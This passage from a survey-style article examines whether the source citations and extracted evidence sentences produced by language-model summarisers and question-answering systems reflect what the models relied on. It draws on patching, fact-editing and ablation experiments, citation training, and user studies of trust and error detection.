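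Here, both prompts asked for the capital of Uganda. One included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included a sentence of similar form about something else. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant. The measure *d* is the model's score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, minus its score for a full stop. The effect of a patch is

(*d* after the patch − *d* with the irrelevant document) / (*d* with the relevant document − *d* with the irrelevant document)

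A result of 1 means that the patch fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The word "Uganda" in the question was one of the most important places. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the activations at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. Van Dort and Heuss think the model detects that the document and the question name the same thing, and marks the second "Uganda" as a match. Later layers combine this with many other small signals. Disrupting one attention head in the middle of the network removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, although no single component could produce a citation.

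The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", had some effect on whether it cited the document but was not among the strongest influences. One would expect a central role if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss also amplified the components that promote citing, which restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model.

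But the evidence is narrow. It comes from one small model answering questions about single facts, and the patched examples all shared one template. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell how much answering and citing overlap. Matching names was also a good strategy in this task, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A document about Uganda's rivers would have been a harder test. When the researchers amplified the same components on questions that need several documents, the share of responses citing exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

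### Changing the fact in the passage

The planting test moves a citation without changing the facts. Abbas and colleagues instead changed a number in the passages, which comes close to testing the first of Wallat and colleagues' conditions. In one example, they changed the year in the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the altered passages.

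The share of claims that kept the original number ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims that followed the passages. Citations were therefore almost no help in telling the two kinds of claim apart.

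These rates depend on how far the number was moved. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims kept the original date when the new one was two to five years away, and 16.3% did when it was 120 to 200 years away. The smaller change is the fairer test, because a model may be right to reject a date that is two centuries out. Abbas and colleagues also found that their first version had left some original numbers in the passages' titles, where the models could read them. Correcting this cut the measured rates by about a third to five sixths, depending on the model and the questions.

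Khan and Bhuyan's baseline was the same Qwen2.5-7B model. Its answers usually followed the altered passages, yet its citations often moved to passages with planted words. The results are compatible because a model can take a fact from one passage and cite another. One test measures where the answer came from, and the other what affects which passage the model cites.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the remembered claims with programs that check whether a passage supports a claim, but the programs did no better than chance. The paper attributes this to a basic limit of checking support, since a model answering from memory will pick a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument for ordinary documents, where memory and passage usually agree. The weakness of these checkers probably also contributed to the result, because the passages cited for remembered claims in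 this experiment no longer contained the number, and a good checker should have detected the mismatch.

### Removing what the model cited

An experiment with a larger model suggests that citations often do point to something the model needed. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested agents built on Mistral-Small-4-119B. The agents answer questions by exploring a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities with text attached. They typically visited ten to twelve entities per question and cited about two. The researchers excluded questions the model could answer from memory, which left 25.

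Removing the cited entities and rerunning the standard agent changed 76% of its answers, while removing the same number of random entities changed 31%. The citations were far more informative than a random selection, but they were not complete, since the agent kept only 14 of its 19 correct answers when given the cited entities alone.

Another version of the agent had to submit its evidence before its answer, much like a summariser that extracts first. When it was given only the cited entities, 7 of its 20 correct answers stayed correct. Some of the drop may have occurred because removing the other entities broke the network the agent uses to navigate. When the researchers kept the network and blocked only the text attached to uncited entities, 15 of the 20 stayed correct. But choosing the evidence first did not ensure that it was sufficient, because the agent had already seen other material.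 With so few questions, the exact percentages aren't reliable.

### Training a model to cite what it relied on

If ablation can show which passages a model relied on, it can also provide a training signal for citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, start with a model that writes a statement followed by the numbers of the source sentences it cites. For each statement *r*, the model samples ten possible lists of sentences. Each list *E* receives a reward:

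reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | document without *E*)

This reward equals the comprehensiveness of the list minus its sufficiency gap, because the terms for the whole document cancel out. A list scores well if the cited sentences alone make the statement probable and the rest of the document does not. The system keeps the list with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model on these choices so that it would write better citations at the first attempt.

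The reward handles duplicate sentences well because it gives the model a strong incentive to cite both. In the ferry example, the rescue claim has a probability of 0.57 given S2 alone and 0.55 given the report without S2, so the reward for citing only S2 is 0.04. If the claim has a probability of 0.60 given S2 and S5 together, the reward for citing both is 3.0, because the probability without them is only 0.03.

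Chuang and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could already cite sources. Picking the best of the sampled citation lists raised its average citation score (F1) over five tasks from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. On summaries of government reports, all three versions raised the score from 84.5 to about 89. In one of those summaries, a statement about data privacy combined three source sentences. The model first cited two of them and an irrelevant neighbouring sentence, while the list with the highest reward contained all three and no others.

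GPT-4o produced these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The results therefore show that selecting citations for reliance also improves support, but they don't measure how many citations were faithful before or after training. ContextCite looks for influential sentences directly, but in the same comparison it scored 78.8 on the government reports, even with 256 ablations. Chuang and colleagues think it is harder to estimate every sentence's importance from scratch than to choose among lists the model has already written. Some sentences may also have influenced a statement without supporting it, which GPT-4o would have counted as errors. ContextCite used a different version of Llama, so the comparison can't establish either explanation.

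The method helps little with claims the model has memorised. If "Berlin" is just as probable with or without the document, every list, even an empty one, gets a reward close to zero, so training doesn't clearly favour leaving the claim uncited. Wallat and colleagues would prefer the model to omit the citation or list "model memory" as the source.

### From answers to summaries

The percentages from question answering shouldn't be applied directly to summaries. Many of the questions concern facts that a model could have learned in training, but it could not have learned most of the contents of a new document that way. No model could have known that 84 people were aboard the ferry, so if the number appears in a summary, the model almost certainly took it from S2. This fits Abbas and colleagues' results. When Qwen2.5-7B could not produce the original number from memory, only 2.9% of its claims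 kept that number after the edit, compared with 13% when it could.

A model can also cite the wrong sentence for a fact it took from the source rather than from memory. For example, it could take the rescue from S5 and cite S2. The planting experiments suggest that models tend to cite sentences that share words with the summary. This would often lead to the right sentence when a summary copies its source closely. It would work less well for "a known steering fault", because S3 resembles that phrase more closely than S4 does, even though S4 is the source of "known".

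The finding about matching names is harder to apply here. Most sentences in an article about one ferry concern that ferry, so a shared name would do little to distinguish them. It could matter more in a summary of several articles about different people or places.

A model's memory is more likely to influence its summary when the subject is familiar. *MemoReason* (2026) tested how well models reason over documents after replacing their people, places and other entities with fictitious ones. Performance fell significantly in tests of models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B. This suggests that even recent models get some help from familiarity when they could work from the document alone.

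What a model has learned can also override a document it is summarising. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short reports. The reports in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one version and contradicted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim acceptably, either unchanged or with a separate disclaimer, in 99% of its summaries of the agreeing versions and 66.7% of those of the contradicting versions. All the models tested showed some gap, and it was generally larger in the larger models. On historical, political and scientific questions where models had no firm view, every model gave an acceptable summary at least 86.6% of the time when simply asked to summarise.

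Some of these failures do not involve memory replacing the source. Many of the reports contained health misinformation or social bias, which developers train models to resist, and Claude often refused to summarise them. Other models reversed the claim without telling the reader. An evidence sentence would be useful in those cases, because a reader could see that it contradicts the summary. If the model's memory agreed with the document, the reader would see no contradiction, even if the summary came from memory.

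Instructions may also matter. When Tao and colleagues told models to use only the supplied sentences and to draw on all parts of the text, the text supported a larger share of the output. They report that similar prompts also reduced hallucination in summaries of several documents. These results concern whether the text supports the output, not whether the model used the passages it cites, but a summariser with strict instructions probably makes fewer claims from memory that then need citations.

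Few studies have tested this directly on summaries. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes one fact in a source, for example from "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and measures how much less probable a fixed summary becomes. A large drop suggests that the summary includes the fact. A test of reliance needs this kind of edit, but the method is designed to find omissions and can score a summary from any writer. It would show what a summariser relied on only if the model used for scoring had also written the summary. No study appears to have run the planting test on a summariser's evidence sentences, though this would only require appending a phrase from the summary to an unrelated sentence and checking whether the citation moved.

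The risk can vary within a sentence. In its summary about the London mayoral election, BART learned from the article that the prime minister was speaking, but got the name "Cameron" from its training. A reader could not tell from a single citation at the end of such a sentence that it covers the speech but not the name.

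## What can readers learn from the extracted sentences?

A reader may want evidence sentences for three purposes. To check whether a summary is right, the reader needs sentences that support it. To find out why the model wrote it, the reader needs sentences the model relied on. To judge what the summary left out, the reader needs to know how the extractor chose the sentences. The same two sentences may be useful for one of these purposes but not for another.

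### Three purposes on the ferry report

In the worked example, the system displays S2 (everyone came off safely) and S3 (the operator blamed a steering fault). S2 is enough to confirm the rescue, whichever sentence the abstractor used. A reader who finds no support for "known" in either sentence can search the rest of the report.

A supporting sentence can still mislead if a later sentence in the document contradicts it. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI products that draft doctors' notes from consultations, describes notes that recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. A link to the clinician's first mention of the treatment would seem to confirm such a note. Readers checking a summary therefore need to see contradicting sentences as well as supporting ones.

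To find out why a model made a mistake, the reader needs the sentences the model relied on. Suppose the summary says that the ferry ran aground in March. A search for similar sentences would probably return S1, which reports the grounding without a date. S1 is enough to make a reader suspicious, but the word "March" occurs only in S4, as the month of the inspectors' warning. A developer who saw only S1 might think the abstractor had invented the date, but S4 shows that it attached a date to the wrong event.

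Omissions are harder to detect and explain. If the summary says only that everyone was rescued after a steering fault, S2 and S3 fully support it, and the reader has no reason to suspect anything is missing. Reading the whole report would reveal the omission, but not why the extractor dropped S4. To find that out, someone would have to change the position, length and wording of S4 one at a time, rerunning the extractor after each change.

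*One note in three* found omissions in 15.4% of the notes it audited. Linking each sentence in those notes to its source would not have revealed them. Users also cannot learn why a model selected one source over other candidates, which Schreieder and colleagues list as an open problem.

### Is a plausible explanation enough?

The argument for accepting plausible evidence is that readers can use it to check a summary regardless of how the model produced that summary. Similarly, a journalist may write a fact from memory and look up a source afterwards, and readers can still check the fact against that source. A strictly faithful explanation could even be less useful for checking. If the model took a correct date from its parameters rather than the source text, a faithful explanation would give no source for the date, while a search afterwards might find one.

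*Traceable Text* (2024) provides the best evidence for this view because it tested summaries that were linked to their sources only after they were written. GPT-4 summarised medical notes, and a chain of prompts then split each summary into claims and linked them to passages in the note. Twenty people, most recruited through a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors. Each person answered two questions with the links and two without. They got 70% right with the links, taking 1.8 minutes per question, and 12.5% right without them, taking 2.9 minutes.

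The questions were deliberately tricky, and each required the reader to notice a disagreement between the note and the summary. On summaries that doctors had already validated, the difference was smaller (90% against 75%) and not statistically significant. Even so, these readers caught errors using links that were not guaranteed to show which sentences the summariser had relied on.

The first objection is that an error can happen to produce a true claim. Suppose the abstractor misreads S3, where the operator blames the fault, as an admission that the operator had known about the fault. The summary says "known", a search finds S4, and the reader correctly accepts the claim. But the reader doesn't discover the misreading, and if the abstractor makes the same mistake with the next report, there may be no sentence like S4 to make the claim true.

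Memorised claims cause a similar problem. If a model supplies a prime minister's name from training, the name will be correct until someone else takes office, and until then a search will find articles that confirm it. Biased selection can also go undetected, however many claims a reader checks. If a summariser regularly picks sentences that blame the operator and drops those that blame the inspectors, every claim in its summaries may still be fully supported.

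People may also mistake the source sentences for an explanation of how the model produced its summary. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), nine participants treated ChatGPT's responses as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. Two of them got this impression from the sources it cited. One said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation". Three other participants, all knowledgeable about language models, rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain itself in this way.

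*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that plausibility is an aim of the person giving the explanation, not a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach, assign blame or check someone's understanding, but also to justify themselves and persuade. If a company picks evidence sentences because users find them convincing, its purpose is closer to persuasion, even if every sentence is genuine.

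Both sides seem right about different situations. Plausible evidence is enough for someone checking one claim in one summary, provided the evidence is complete and they read it, but not for someone deciding whether to trust the system with the next thousand documents. The usefulness of plausible evidence therefore depends largely on how often people read it.

### Trust and error detection

Most people don't check citations. In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address, for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Overall, they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. When they had checked the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Checking may have removed the unearned trust, although the people who checked may have been more sceptical to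 begin with.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment in which 4,927 Americans rated answers from Google's AI search. Reference links raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it, and it made no difference whether the links were all valid. But the invalid version usually replaced only one reference in each answer, and for two of the nine questions the original answer already contained a bad one. The result shows that people overlook one bad link among several, but not that they would trust an answer just as much if every link were bad.

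Two other experiments measured whether people made the right decision, and they got opposite results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* gave 308 people difficult factual questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. *HoT* (2025) had 63 students judge whether a model's worked answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some students saw highlights on the key facts in the question and on the places where the answer used them.

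| What people saw | Right decisions when the AI was right | Right decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance*) | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer with source links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Worked answer without highlights (*HoT*) | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Worked answer with highlights | 84.5% | 54.8% |

Source links helped people judge both right and wrong answers, while highlights made them better at accepting right answers but worse at rejecting wrong ones. Highlights also cut the average decision time from 62 to 47 seconds, which may be partly because people accepted answers too readily. *HoT* estimates that highlights would still improve accuracy overall, because models are usually right. Based on the figures in the table, this is true only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, people would miss 45% of the wrong answers with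 highlights, compared with 28% without them.

The difference may lie in whether the evidence added new information. The source links led to real web pages, which were mostly accurate, so they could contradict a wrong answer. The highlights marked text that the students already had, and the same model chose what to mark. Evidence sentences can help readers catch an error if the system shows the one that conflicts with the summary, as *Traceable Text* often must have done, but seeing only sentences that agree may simply reassure them.

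The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so other differences between them could explain part of this gap.

In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a display designed to include disagreement. Their program splits a sentence of an AI answer into claims and sorts excerpts from all the cited papers into those that support a claim and those that contradict it. Fifteen students each spent ten minutes on one claim with this display and ten minutes on another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which display they had used scored the rewritten claims 4.00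 on average after the new display and 2.87 after the chatbot. Factual correctness was also higher after the new display, at 4.13 compared with 3.07. These readers had a set task and plenty of time for each claim, so the study shows how the evidence can help people who use it.

Warning readers about unsupported claims may lower their trust without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to edit AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars missions. One interface let them click on an AI answer to see the matching source text. The other broke each answer into claims, marked those without support, and listed claims from the papers that the answer had left out. The second interface lowered trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants kept about as much of the AI's draft as they did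 with the first. On a measure where 1 means no edits, they scored 0.75 with the second interface and 0.73 with the first.

The measure counts changed words, so it can't show whether participants corrected more of the important errors. Participants also found the detailed interface harder to use, and some felt short of time. Still, the study gives designers reason to doubt that listing everything a summary left out will solve the problem of omissions.

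### What human ratings can establish

Developers usually evaluate evidence sentences by asking people to rate them or by comparing them with sentences that people have marked. Both methods suit a system designed for checking summaries, because people can judge well whether S2 supports a claim. But like the relevance ratings for EASE, they measure plausibility and cannot establish faithfulness, because neither examines how the system produced the summary.

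Suppose an annotator marks S2 as the evidence for the rescue, but the abstractor used S5. A system that correctly reports S5 gets no credit, while one that displays S2 gets full marks. A system can therefore agree more with annotators while becoming less faithful. Accepting S5 as an answer too would make the scoring fairer to the first system, but it would still not penalise the second.

B and colleagues had analysts rate source sentences for both human-written and GPT-3.5 summaries. The analysts could judge support in the same way for both, so a high rating isn't evidence of how a model worked. On the cyber-security reports, specialists gave "full support" more often than general analysts did. A reader's knowledge can reasonably affect how plausible an explanation seems, but it doesn't affect what the model relied on.

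Ratings could still be a useful clue if models with convincing explanations also tended to have faithful ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found some evidence of this for explanations that models write in their own words. On two datasets, plausibility scores from GPT-4o correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness based on models' internal activations. Larger models tended to write better explanations, and models trained to follow instructions did well on both measures. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. A correlation across models also gives readers little help in deciding which of one model's explanations to believe.

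Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 measures in the papers they reviewed and sorted them into seven groups. The groups include correctness, relevance, and whether the source supports the text, but none is for reliance.

### Can the explanation predict the next summary?

Another approach is to ask whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with a different input, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability. If a model's answer is that dolphins swim, and its explanation is that all aquatic animals swim, people would expect its answer for starfish to be the same. If it isn't, the explanation has misled them about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

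Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer texts. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they tested whether it contained the expected kinds of information. For news, the procedure was as follows:

1. A model summarises a CNN/DailyMail article and explains its approach in general terms, for example that a summary should cover the key event and its main outcomes.
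2. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into separate points and writes new articles to which it might apply.
3. Annotators check whether every point has a counterpart in the new article. If so, the explanation makes a prediction about that article.
4. The original model summarises the new article, and the annotators count how many of the points appear in the summary.

Precision is the share of points that appear:

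precision = (points of the explanation found in the new summary) / (all points of the explanation)

Generality measures how varied the new articles are. It equals one minus their average similarity to each other, so an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original article scores close to zero.

Limpijankit and colleagues ran the same test on medical advice, using questions patients had sent to a Taiwanese health website. In the table, "before" and "after" indicate whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the summary or advice. People annotated the results for GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Turbo annotated the rest.

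| Model and time of explanation | News: generality | News: precision | Medical: generality | Medical: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, before | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, after | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, before | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
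| GPT-4, after | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The explanations predicted news summaries better than medical advice in every row except the last, where precision was equal. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that summarising is a skill the model can describe in general terms, while medical advice depends on knowledge and can change with small details. In their example, the model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to try a gentler routine, but if they mention having started a high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it.

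The gap in generality is partly due to the prompts, which asked for abstract explanations of the summaries and specific explanations of the medical advice. The medical precision scores are also less reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the news explanations.

The high scores for news may also overstate how well the models explain their summaries, because almost any competent summary covers the key event and a reader could predict that without an explanation. Precision also doesn't fall when a summary includes things that are missing from the explanation. A stricter test would compare each score with the score of a reader who saw no explanation, or one from a different model.

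Limpijankit and colleagues tested explanations in the model's own words, not extracts. An extract can't tell a reader how the model would summarise an article about the Olympics, but it does suggest what would happen if someone edited the article at hand. The same test could run on the ferry report like this:

1. Show readers the report, the summary, and S2 and S3 as its evidence.
2. Give them two edited reports. In one, S3 blames an engine fault. In the other, S4 says that inspectors had found nothing wrong.
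3. Ask which fault each new summary will mention, and whether it will still call the fault "known".
4. Run the summariser several times on each edited report and score the predictions.
5. Repeat the test with readers who see no evidence, and with others who see random sentences from the report.

A reader who thinks the summary is based only on S2 and S3 would predict that editing S4 won't change it. If "known" then disappears from the summary, the extract has misled them. The extract is informative only if readers who see it predict better than those in the comparison groups. A language model could make some of the predictions, allowing a much larger test, but people would have to make enough of them to show whether the extract helps people.

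A variant could address omissions. Readers would study several reports with their extracts, then predict which sentences the extractor will choose from a new report. In Zheng and colleagues' study, students did no better than chance at a similar task with single words, but whole sentences may be easier. If readers did well just by guessing the first three sentences, they would have learned that the summaries probably leave out material from later in the reports.
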